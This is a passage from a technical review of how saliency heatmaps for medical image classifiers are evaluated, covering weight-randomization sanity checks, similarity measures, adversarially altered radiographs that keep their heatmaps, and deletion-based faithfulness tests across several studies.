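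Sigut and colleagues do not blame the heatmap methods for this, since equally good networks may rely on different parts of the photograph.

They also counted how often each region scored highest. In early glaucoma, the rim of the optic disc usually thins first in the lower and upper sectors on the temple side. On the team's own photographs, the lower sector scored highest in 17% of the cases that the networks classified as glaucoma and 10% of those they classified as healthy, which fits the medical criteria. The upper sector's results did not fit, since it scored highest in 10% of cases classified as glaucoma and 12% of those classified as healthy. On G1020, an outside collection where the networks performed at about chance, the background was most often the highest-scoring region, in 26% of cases.

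Highlighting the background may not be a mistake. Sigut and colleagues cite experiments in which networks still detected glaucoma after researchers covered the whole optic disc, perhaps by using the nerve fibres around it.

### Six layers of the lower back

Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025), in *LAYER*, studied low back pain that originates in muscle and the surrounding connective tissue. They collected 2,613 three-dimensional ultrasound scans from 113 people, 72 of them with chronic pain. They also had matching shear-wave scans, which measure tissue stiffness, for 1,392 of the ultrasound scans. One network divided each scan into six tissue layers, from the skin down to the muscle, and another predicted pain. The team scored each layer by blanking it out and recording how much the prediction changed, so each explanation consists of six numbers.

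In the ordinary scans, the deep fascial membrane, a sheet of connective tissue over the muscle, scored highest at 0.420, and muscle scored 0.279. In the shear-wave scans, muscle scored highest at 0.625.

For the randomization test, the team gave the pain network random weights and recomputed the scores. The mean score fell nearly 1,500-fold, from 0.125 to 0.0000845, and the team concluded that the scores reflect what the network had learned.

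A drop in the size of the scores is weak evidence, because a random network's output may hardly react to any change in the scan. If three layers score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with trained weights and 0.0004, 0.0003 and 0.0002 with random ones, the scores fall a thousandfold but their rank correlation is 1. A doctor looking at the ranking would see no difference. The ranking could stay the same because blanking out a thicker layer removes more of the scan. Volume did affect the ranking in the ordinary scans, where muscle fell to last place when the team divided each score by the layer's volume. To test the pattern, the team would have to compare the order of the layers before and after randomization.

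Zeng and colleagues also compared their method with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, but without a randomization test. They added or removed tissue layers in the order each method ranked them and recorded the change in the output. Their method did best, which is unsurprising because its scores already measure the effect of removing a layer.

There is less evidence for other types of images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 review, covers 14 studies, and in five of them the researchers checked only whether the explanations looked plausible. For brain tumours on MRI, *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* lists weight randomization, occlusion and added noise as checks.

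### The verdicts side by side

The studies differ in almost every part of the test.

| Study | Images | Weights randomized | How the researchers compared maps | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Photographs, digits, clothing | Layer by layer from the output, and one layer at a time | Rank correlation (signed and absolute), SSIM, edge directions | Judgement |
| Young and colleagues, 2019 | Skin lesions | Five selected layers, from the output | SSIM | Judgement |
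| Arun and colleagues, 2020 pilot | Chest radiographs | Layer by layer from the output | Rank correlation, and Dice overlap with the disease box | Judgement |
| Arun and colleagues, 2021 | Chest radiographs | All, at the end of a cascade | SSIM of signed maps | Below the mean SSIM of 50 pairs of maps |
| Venkatesh and colleagues, 2022 and 2024 | Arm and hand radiographs | Not given in the abstracts | Not given in the abstracts | In 2022, the chest study's framework |
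| Sigut and colleagues, 2023 | Optic nerve photographs | All at once | Rank correlation of sector shares | Judgement |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | Ultrasound of the back | All at once | Mean size of the scores | Judgement |

The next table gives their verdicts on weight randomization. A dash means that the study did not run this test on the method.

| Method | Photos 2018 | Skin 2019 | Pneumonia pilot 2020 | Pneumothorax 2021 | Pneumonia 2021 | Arm 2022 | Optic nerve 2023 | Arm 2024 | Back 2025 |
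|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pass | – | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | – |
| SmoothGrad | Pass (labels) | – | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | – |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | – | – | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | – |
| Smooth integrated gradients | – | – | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | – | Fail | – |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | – |
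| XRAI | – | – | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | – | Pass | – |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | – | – | Pass | Pass | – | Pass, but failed on labels | – | – |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | – | – | Pass | Pass | – | – | – | – |
| Kernel SHAP | – | Pass | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Score-CAM | – | – | – | – | – | – | Pass, but failed on labels | – | – |
| Occlusion | – | – | – | – | – | – | Pass | – | Pass |

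For SmoothGrad in 2018, the entry refers to the label randomization test, where its maps changed substantially.

Every method with more than two verdicts has at least one verdict that disagrees with the rest. Grad-CAM has the best record, with seven passes in eight verdicts, and XRAI has the worst, with four fails in five. These counts overstate the evidence somewhat, since three of the nine columns come from one team and two from another. Verdicts on the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and both versions of integrated gradients vary from study to study.

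### One pair of maps, three scores

The choice of similarity measure alone can turn a fail into a pass. For each small window of two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM is

$$\frac{C_1 + 2\,m\,m'}{C_1 + m^2 + m'^2}\cdot\frac{C_2 + 2q}{C_2 + v + v'},$$

where $m$ and $m'$ are the average values of $A$ and $B$ in the window, $v$ and $v'$ their variances, $q$ their covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants. If both maps are blank in a window, the variances and the covariance are zero, and the score is 1.

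If black air fills 60% of an arm radiograph, integrated gradients with a black baseline are exactly zero there, whatever the weights. Suppose randomization replaces the map on the arm itself with unrelated values that are as often positive as negative. With both maps on a scale from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.04 in each, and the usual $C_2$ of 0.0009, a window on the arm has an SSIM of about 0.01.

| Measure | Similarity of the two maps |
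|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.60 |
| Rank correlation, absolute values | 0.92 |
| Rank correlation, signed values | 0.00 |

The absolute values correlate at 0.92 because both maps are lowest over the air. If the signs are kept, the zeros fall in the middle of both rankings and contribute nothing to the correlation. The method would therefore pass the test under signed rank correlation but fail it if absolute values were used.

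The 2018 results for integrated gradients follow this pattern, because only the signed rank correlation collapsed while the absolute rank correlation and SSIM stayed high. In the 2021 chest study, Arun and colleagues kept the signs but measured SSIM, and integrated gradients failed on both diseases. Keeping the signs does not help much with SSIM if large parts of both maps are blank.

Scores also depend on how the maps are rescaled. The original test stretched each map to a fixed range, so one extreme pixel sets the scale for all the others. If such a pixel shrinks the variance in the example from 0.04 to 0.0001, the score for two unrelated patches rises from 0.01 to $0.0009/0.0011$, or 0.82. In 2023, Binder, Weber and colleagues, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, instead scaled each map by its second moment (the average of its squared values), which depends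 less on a single pixel.

Their main criticism is that noise can score well. They proved that if the average brightness is fixed and the covariance is not negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Random noise has zero covariance, so a method that draws noise and ignores the image and the network gets nearly the best possible score. Gradients in these networks behave rather like noise, which would give the plain gradient an advantage over smoother methods. On the pneumonia images of the 2021 study, the plain gradient's maps had the lowest SSIM of all eight methods after randomization, probably in part because of noise.

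Rank correlation has the same weakness as SSIM, but the top-scoring method can still depend on which one is used. In their pilot on pneumonia images, Arun and colleagues used rank correlation and found that Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across two architectures. In the full study they used SSIM and found that XRAI's maps were the most similar.

### Pixels or sectors

The glaucoma study compares maps by sector, which changes what counts as similar. Suppose the background fills 60% of a photograph and the six sectors of the disc fill between 4% and 11% each. Two maps of evenly scattered noise would not correlate pixel by pixel, but they would agree closely by sector, because each map's share of bright pixels in a region would roughly match that region's area. Binder and colleagues' point about noise therefore applies to comparisons by pixel but probably much less to this one, where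 noise could even fail the test.

Comparing maps by sector can also miss changes within a sector. If randomization moved a bright spot from one edge of a sector to the other, the sector's share of bright pixels would stay the same.

The cut-off of 75% of the maximum, which Sigut and colleagues chose by trial, also affects the sector shares. In a map with one very bright pixel, only a handful of pixels may exceed the cut-off, and the shares then depend on where they fall. Such shares would change easily after both randomization and retraining, which may partly explain why trained networks agreed so little.

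The chest study had a related problem, because Grad-CAM's maps had only 10 by 10 cells, which the software stretched to the size of the radiograph. A change in one cell alters a large patch of the final map, and Arun and colleagues note that this may have affected Grad-CAM's repeatability and reproducibility scores.

### How many layers lose their weights

Guided backpropagation is the clearest example of a verdict that depends on how many layers are randomized. It failed in 2018, when it was judged on the whole cascade, and passed in the chest and glaucoma studies, which judged it on fully random networks. Apart from differences caused by the bug in the 2018 code, the studies mostly agree on how the method behaves but differ on which step of the cascade should decide the verdict.

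Binder and colleagues argue that the early steps of a cascade are a poor basis for failing a saliency method. At these steps, the network has the form $g(\phi(x), \theta)$, where $\phi$ is the lower part that keeps its weights and $\theta$ are the random weights of the upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to some region of the image, then no choice of $\theta$ can make the output depend on that region. An accurate heatmap must leave the region dark before and after randomization, so the two maps will look somewhat alike. On a radiograph, the air around the patient is often such a region.

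They illustrated this with VGG-16, a network for everyday photographs. They kept the weights up to layer 12, replaced the rest with five different sets of random weights, and made maps by layer-wise relevance propagation. The maps still marked the outline of a fish and the features of a face as relevant, and a lake and the grass as irrelevant. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged, the scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the originals after one layer was randomized.

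This helps explain the skin lesion result, since Young and colleagues randomized only five selected layers and some of the remaining similarity could be legitimate. It may also be relevant to the glaucoma networks. ResNet50 and Xception, the architectures on which guided backpropagation and Score-CAM failed the label test, have skip connections, while VGG19 and Inception v3 do not. This is only a guess, because the label test retrains the network instead of randomizing it.

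Binder and colleagues also tested the maps by replacing the regions each one ranked highest with a blurred copy and measuring how far the network's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient methods on this test. One of the three networks was a DenseNet-121, which several of the chest studies also used, but the images were photographs.

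They take this as evidence that the randomization test underrates these methods. The evidence is not conclusive, because blurring edges may worsen any network's predictions, and guided backpropagation highlights edges. In a similar benchmark from 2019, a plain edge detector beat two gradient methods on one measure.

One way to judge how fast a map should change is to compare it with the change in the network's accuracy. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of electrocardiograms, did this for a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Within the first three steps of randomization, every method's correlation with its original maps fell at the same rate as the network's AUC. For most methods, the correlation reached nearly zero. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation kept some correlation even when the whole network was random. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad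 had passed some of the tests on images. If the study used absolute gradients, that could explain part of the difference.

### What the pass rule forgives

Only the 2021 chest study had a numerical threshold, the average similarity between two patients' maps. Chest radiographs share a layout, so the maps of different patients look alike. This raises the threshold, which makes the test easier to pass because scores must fall below it.

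Suppose that after randomization a method's maps have an SSIM of 0.40 with the originals, because the method still traces the outline of the body. If two patients' chest maps have an SSIM of 0.43, the method passes, because 0.40 is lower. Maps of two MURA images might have an SSIM of only 0.25, because the dataset contains hands, elbows and upper arms at many angles. The same method would then fail, although it depends on the weights just as much.

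This could explain why Grad-CAM failed on arm radiographs in 2022 after passing everywhere else. A random network's feature maps probably respond more to the arm than to the black air, so Grad-CAM's bright area would tend to stay on the arm. Another patient's arm is elsewhere in the image, so the threshold would be low. But the images were no more alike in 2024, when Grad-CAM passed, so the layout can't be the whole explanation.

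The rule also gives arbitrary verdicts in two extreme cases. A method that produces pure noise has an SSIM near zero both after randomization and between patients. A method that always highlights the same central area, with a little noise, has a high SSIM in both comparisons. In each case the two numbers are practically equal, so the method passes or fails by chance.

*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026) describes a better rule. The researchers get the lower reference value by comparing the map with that of another image of the same class, much as in the chest study. They get the upper one by splitting a set of 25 trained output layers in half and measuring how well the two halves' maps agree. A method whose correlation stays near the upper value after randomization does not respond to the network. If the two reference values are close together, as they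 would be for pure noise or a fixed central blob, researchers can see that the test cannot tell a good method from a bad one. The study is small, with 24 images for the output layer and 12 for the cascade.

### Changing the task and repairing the test

Test results also depend on what the network has to recognise. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments on images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another the digit. The maps highlighted the object that determined each network's answer and looked different from the maps of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. If an image contains only one object, nearly any map will be bright there, and a random network's map can resemble a trained network's for that reason alone.

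The same experiment would be possible with chest radiographs. Two networks could each learn to recognise one of two findings that often occur together, such as pneumothorax and support devices. A useful saliency method should then give different maps for the two networks on the same image. This test would be more relevant to clinics than a comparison with random weights.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2023 criticism, tried to repair the original test. Their "smooth" version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before the comparison, so that noise improves a method's score less. The gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Similarity after randomization rose most for gradient methods and hardly at all for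 guided backpropagation.

Their "efficient" version does without a similarity measure. It sorts the values of each map into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram (a measure of how evenly the values are spread over the bins), and scores the relative rise when all the weights become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the trained network's map and $\hat e$ is the random network's map. If the trained network's map has 85% of its pixels in one of four bins and 5% in each of the other three, its entropy is 0.59. If the random network's map spreads its pixels evenly over the bins, its entropy is 1.39, and the score is 1.36.

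On this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, the reverse of the 2018 order. But the histogram ignores position. In the 2-by-2 Grad-CAM example, the bright cell moved from the top left to the bottom right when the weights became random. Both maps have one bright cell and three dark ones, so their entropies are equal and the score is 0 despite the move.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the three versions are by checking whether their results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, one of the new versions scored higher than the original in all 16 comparisons, though often by less than the spread between repeated runs. No version scored above 0.74.

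In their experiments on photographs, digits and clothing, the maps from every method changed to some degree when the weights became random. This is their most relevant finding for the medical verdicts, because it means that every method passes a yes-or-no test, and whether one fails depends on how much change a researcher requires. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, describes both new versions for researchers who work with brain scans, but none of the medical studies in the tables above used either.

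## Heatmaps that depend on the model but do not reveal its errors, 2023–2026

A randomization test, even an improved one, compares a trained network with a randomized one that would not be used in a hospital. A radiologist has only the trained network and wants to know whether its answer for a particular patient is right. A heatmap helps with that only if it tends to look different when the network is wrong. Researchers have tested on chest radiographs whether heatmaps do this, both by altering images until the network failed and by collecting the ordinary errors that networks make at new hospitals.

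### Altered radiographs with the same heatmap

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, set two conditions for a trustworthy heatmap. It should change when a change to the image substantially alters the prediction (sensitivity) and stay the same when the prediction does (robustness). They trained a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-152 on CheXpert radiographs to recognise five findings, and both models reached an AUC of 0.88 on 202 test radiographs. They then tested seven heatmap methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Grad-CAM, guided Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and XRAI.

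The sensitivity test used techniques from adversarial attacks, which search for tiny changes to an image that make a network fail. The search had to flip the network's prediction without changing the heatmap, and it succeeded for every method. In one example, the DenseNet's predicted probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, although the altered radiograph looked the same as the original.

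For the robustness test, the search kept the prediction fixed and shifted the heatmap towards a bright square in the top right corner, where there is no disease. This also worked, though Grad-CAM heatmaps were the hardest to shift.

| Range over seven methods and two networks | Sensitivity test | Robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the original images | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AUC on the altered images | 0.01–0.05 | 0.88 |
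| SSIM with the original heatmap | 0.76–0.88 | 0.32–0.54 |
| SSIM with the target square | – | 0.65–0.94 |
| Prediction-saliency correlation | 0.02–0.26 | 0.01–0.13 |

The last row is the summary measure that Zhang and colleagues proposed. It relies on the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for two identical distributions and grows as they differ. For each image $i$, they measured how far the prediction moved, from $p_i$ to $p_i'$, and how far the heatmap moved, from $m_i$ to $m_i'$. Then they correlated the two across images:

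$$\text{PSC} = \operatorname{corr}_i\Big(\mathrm{JSD}(p_i, p_i'),\; \mathrm{JSD}(m_i, m_i')\Big)$$

They regarded values above 0.5 as high, and no method came near that.

I would put more weight on the AUC and SSIM figures than on this correlation. In the robustness test the predictions barely change, so the heatmap changes have almost nothing to correlate with and a value near zero is almost inevitable. In the sensitivity test, a method whose maps changed by the same large amount for every flipped image would also score about zero. The SSIM figures don't have this problem, and 0.76 or more is high. In the 2021 chest study, Grad-CAM maps of two different patients had an SSIM of about 0.44 to 0.54, though that study used another network and other images.

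These images came from a deliberate search. They prove that a heatmap can stay the same while the diagnosis fails, but they don't show how often this happens with unaltered radiographs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a research prototype from a commercial vendor, which they could run but not inspect. They altered radiographs to fool three networks of their own and gave the altered images to the prototype, which produced its own heatmaps. Its average AUC over four findings fell by 8.6%, while the SSIM between its heatmaps for the original and altered images stayed above 0.88. This is limited evidence that the heatmaps fail to reveal errors, because with such a modest fall in AUC, many of the predictions probably changed very little, and their heatmaps would not be expected to change either. The four cases shown in the paper are stronger evidence, because in each of them the probability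 changed a lot and the heatmap barely did.

Two physicians tried to pick out the altered image in 270 pairs, each with an original and an altered radiograph, after practising on 150 labelled pairs. The one with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right on 121 pairs (44.8%), and the one with 2 years on 63 (23.3%). Guessing would give about 135 correct answers, so the more experienced reader did no better than chance, and the other did far worse than chance can explain. That reader may have left many pairs unanswered, or may have seen a difference and consistently picked the wrong image. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the changes are hard to see and that experience helps. The results support the claim that the alterations are hard to identify, but not the claim about experience.

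### Ordinary errors at three sites

Few people tamper with radiographs, but networks often perform worse at hospitals that did not supply their training images. In November 2026, Chapagai and colleagues published a study that tested whether heatmaps reveal these errors. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, 400 per radiograph in this study, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention can update each patch's list with information from every other patch. An additional list, the class token, gathers the information that the output layer uses.

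The two networks performed about equally well at the training hospital, with average AUCs of 0.847 and 0.837. Chapagai and colleagues then ran them on test images from the NIH, Stanford (the CheXpert images on which radiologists had outlined findings) and two hospitals in Hanoi (VinDr-CXR). A decision is a network's judgment of whether one finding, such as a pneumothorax, is present on one radiograph, and a flag is a decision that the finding is present.

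| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs | 21,834 | 720 | 3,000 |
| Decisions per network | 262,008 | 5,760 | 36,000 |
| Flags, DenseNet / transformer | 19,862 / 20,214 | 480 / 679 | 1,160 / 1,502 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 36% / 34% | 53% / 51% | 43% / 37% |

Each network made 303,768 decisions in total. Roughly half to two thirds of the flags were wrong, so a reliable warning sign would have been very useful. The networks also failed in new ways when moved from the NIH to Stanford. With a threshold tuned at the NIH, the DenseNet found 42.4% of edema cases there but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked Stanford's patients quite well.

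To turn each heatmap into a number, the team outlined the chest on every radiograph with segmentation software and calculated the map's enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heatmap's total that lies in the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest fills half the image and holds 80% of the heatmap's total, $E$ is 1.6, which is about the median for the DenseNet's flags. An evenly spread map scores 1. Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues predicted in writing that maps would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, that maps of wrong flags would be less concentrated than maps of correct ones, and that adding enrichment to the network's confidence would help detect errors.

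Only the prediction about new hospitals had much support, and only for the DenseNet. The DenseNet's maps were less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps were more concentrated for some findings and less for others.

They measured error detection as the probability that a correct flag scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They measured confidence as the distance between the network's output and its threshold.

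| Separating correct from wrong flags | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| DenseNet, change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| Transformer, confidence | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
| Transformer, change from adding enrichment | 0.000 | +0.005 | +0.002 |

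At the training hospital, enrichment was close to chance at detecting the network's errors, and confidence was clearly better, though still modest. The rows on adding enrichment compare a statistical model with and without it. The model combines confidence with the agreement between the network's answers for a radiograph and its mirror image. The team fitted both versions on half of the NIH test patients, as a hospital would have to before moving the network. Adding enrichment never helped by more than 0.011, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals.

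### Why the relation reversed

Adding enrichment made the DenseNet's error detection worse on the Hanoi data. In the NIH data, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the fitted model treated concentration as a sign of error. In the Hanoi data, they were wrong less often. Two other heatmap methods, LIME and SHAP, shifted in the same direction, so the reversal isn't specific to Grad-CAM.

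Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of it to the mix of findings, because some findings always have more concentrated maps than others. At the NIH, the DenseNet's median enrichment was 1.94 for an enlarged heart and 1.44 for infiltration. Suppose one hospital has 100 flags for each finding, and 30 of the heart flags and 40 of the infiltration flags are correct. Concentrated maps then tend to accompany wrong answers, and enrichment scores about 0.45. If another hospital has the same number of flags, but 70 heart flags and 30 infiltration flags are correct, concentrated maps tend to accompany right answers and the score is 0.70. The maps don't help predict whether a particular heart flag is correct at either hospital. The real data look similar. Within single findings, the DenseNet's median score was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

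A hospital could in theory refit the model with its own labelled cases. Refitting didn't help with flags at any site. It helped with missed findings at Stanford, by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer, because the DenseNet's maps of missed findings were more concentrated than its maps of findings it had rightly called absent. Chapagai and colleagues thought the evidence for these missed findings was strong but fell just short of the threshold. They recommended using the labelled cases to adjust the thresholds and the confidence score instead.

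In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, choosing flags by concentration was slightly worse than keeping them all.

The heatmaps also located findings poorly. In the pointing game at Stanford, the hit rate was 0.888 for the radiologists, 0.575 for the DenseNet and 0.381 for the transformer. The DenseNet's hit rate over all marked findings was lower in Hanoi, at 0.327.

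Enrichment is a coarse measure, which limits what the null result can rule out. A map that highlights the wrong lung or a chest tube can score as high as one that highlights the disease. A finer measure might catch errors that enrichment missed, but there is some evidence against this. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, compared integrated gradients with radiologists' boxes on images from the same Hanoi collection. Even when the network named the wrong disease, its maps put more weight on a real abnormality than expected by chance, so a reader would see a bright area on diseased tissue next to a wrong diagnosis. Readers may well accept such maps, since the radiologists in *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) rated Grad-CAM maps useful for 27 of 90 false predictions.

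### The heatmap is the score, spread over the image

For many networks, there is an exact mathematical reason why wrong flags come with plausible maps. The DenseNet's last convolutional layer produces 1,024 feature maps $A_k$, each a grid of $H$ by $W$ cells (10 by 10 here). Its output layers, or head, average each feature map into one number $a_k$ and compute the score for finding $c$ as $z_c = \sum_k w_{kc}\,a_k + b_c$, where the bias $b_c$ is a constant that training sets for each finding. The cells of the class activation map $M_c$ hold each position's share of the score, so with the averaging and the bias included they add up to

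$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\sum_k w_{kc}\,a_k = HW\,(z_c - b_c).$$

The average value of the map's cells equals the score minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero, so their map sums to the score.

The result also holds for Grad-CAM. In such a network, the derivative of $z_c$ with respect to any cell of feature map $k$ is $w_{kc}/(HW)$, the same at every position. Averaging over positions leaves this value unchanged, so Grad-CAM's map is the class activation map divided by $HW$, with negative cells set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues had already proved that the two methods agree up to a constant. Chapagai and colleagues checked this agreement on eight radiographs and found a largest difference of about 0.000015, compared with a peak value of 31.25.

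The agreement depends on the pooling head. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, showed that with a different head the gradient can vary from cell to cell. Grad-CAM averages away this variation, so its map can highlight places that the network did not use. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient. They proved that, for a network that ends in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM highlights exactly the cells that raise the score. With a pooling head, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and the class activation map coincide.

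The heatmap is therefore not an independent check on the score. Chapagai and colleagues call it "a spatial rearrangement of the evidence" that the score already contains. If the network wrongly gives a patient a high score for pneumonia, the map must contain a lot of positive evidence somewhere, and the DenseNet's evidence is usually in the chest, whether the flag is right or wrong. The equation fixes only the total evidence, so its location could in principle have been informative, but the experiment showed that it mostly wasn't.

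The same equation helps to explain why a heatmap can look the same after the diagnosis changes. For example, with a bias of −3, a four-cell map with values of 12, 4, 0 and 0 has an average of 4, which gives a score of 1 and a probability of 73%. If an altered image produces values of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 1, the score is −2 and the probability is 12%. Software usually divides a heatmap by its highest value before displaying it, so both maps appear as 1, 0.33, 0 and 0. This may be part of what happened to the Grad-CAM maps in the study by Zhang and colleagues, because both of their architectures normally end in a pooling head. When the probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, the score fell by 4.6, so the average of the full map must have fallen by the same amount. Rescaling would have hidden much of that drop.

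### Why a random output layer changes the map

Both networks in the three-site study passed the model randomization test. Chapagai and colleagues replaced the output layer's weights with random values and compared the new Grad-CAM maps with the originals on 200 NIH radiographs. The mean rank correlation was 0.030 for the DenseNet and −0.125 for the transformer. After they also randomized the last block of layers, the correlations were −0.006 and 0.154. They concluded that the maps depend on what the networks learned.

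The DenseNet could be expected to pass the randomization test. Randomizing the output layer leaves all 1,024 feature maps unchanged and alters only the weights in their sum. Random weights are as likely to be positive as negative, so any set of weights $w'$ is exactly as likely as its opposite, $-w'$. Reversing the sign of the weights reverses the sign of every value in the map. If one map has a correlation of $r$ with the original, the other therefore has $-r$, and the average correlation over all possible draws is exactly zero.

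The 2-by-2 example that introduced the test shows this. Before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, the trained network's map is 4, 0, 0, −2. Random weights of −0.3 and 0.8 give −1.2, 0, 0, 3.2, which has a rank correlation of −1 with the trained network's map. Weights of 0.3 and −0.8 are just as likely and give 1.2, 0, 0, −3.2, which has a correlation of 1.

The argument doesn't depend on anything the network has learned. A DenseNet that recognises only chest tubes would give an average of zero, and so would one that has memorised shuffled labels. Later steps of the cascade don't make the test harder, because the output layer is still random. The argument also holds for any method whose signed map reverses sign when the output weights do, which includes the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and Grad-CAM on the transformer. This fits the re-run of the 2018 tests, in which the signed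 correlation for integrated gradients collapsed as soon as the last layer was random. The argument doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals at every layer, so opposite weights do not give opposite maps.

The result is not completely automatic, because a single random draw can land some way from zero, especially if most feature maps share the same pattern, and because the displayed maps omit negative values, which breaks the exact symmetry. The positive values that remain tend to resemble the original map, for a reason that Binder and colleagues proved. Suppose that one part of a layer has activations at least five times as strong as another part of the same size, and that random weights connect both to a unit above. The chance that the weaker part outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 6%. Strongly activated regions therefore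 tend to dominate a map whatever the upper weights are.

For this reason, Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization changes the maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also doubt that the test corresponds to any practical question about a well-trained network.

The randomization test is very easy to pass, at least when researchers compare signed maps by correlation. The DenseNet's output layer has about 14,000 of the network's 7 million weights, and randomizing those alone scrambles the map. A method can pass even when its maps separate correct flags from wrong ones no better than chance, as happened with both of these networks. Failing is still informative, but the result depends on the method as well as the network. Zain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.512 for integrated gradients on a DenseNet-121 and counted it as a marginal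 failure, while Grad-CAM passed easily on the same architecture.

### When the check on faithfulness goes wrong

Faithfulness tests, such as the one Binder and colleagues ran with blurred patches, seem to avoid this weakness because they change the image and not the trained network. In a deletion test, researchers remove the highest-ranked parts of the image first and record how fast the network's confidence falls.

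The difficulty is that a removed part has to be replaced with something. In September 2026, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen examined this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, using a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They compared seven heatmap methods on 116 test scans and handled the removed patches in four ways: replacing them with an extreme dark value, with an extreme bright value, or with the scan's own lowest value, or using attention masking, which replaces nothing and instead blocks the patches inside the transformer so that the other patches cannot draw on them.

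The table gives the average confidence over the whole deletion, so lower is better. Gradient attention rollout is a method for transformers that combines each layer's attention with gradients for the class.

| Order of removal | Dark fill | Scan's lowest value | Bright fill | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
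| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the dark fill, every method was about as good as removing patches at random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. The scores were all near one third, which is what a network with three classes would average if its output no longer depended on the scan. The dark patches probably disrupted the network so much that it made little difference which ones the researchers removed. With attention masking, the gap between random removal and the best methods was 0.176. In the figures Poolpol and colleagues report, only the dark fill made the methods look like random removal, although they write that fixed fills in general did.

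The order of the two best methods also changed with the fill, although the gaps between them were small compared with the uncertainty. The proof by Draelos and Carin covers convolutional networks that end in a single fully connected layer, not transformers like this one, so HiResCAM's poor scores don't contradict it.

Another choice, whether to use a separate map for each diagnosis, had a larger effect. Grad-CAM makes such maps, whereas plain attention maps show which patches the network drew on and are the same for every diagnosis. A deletion test that tracks the confidence in one diagnosis therefore favours Grad-CAM. To even this out, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random removal. It went from the best method to one of the worst, behind the last layer's plain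 attention at 0.407.

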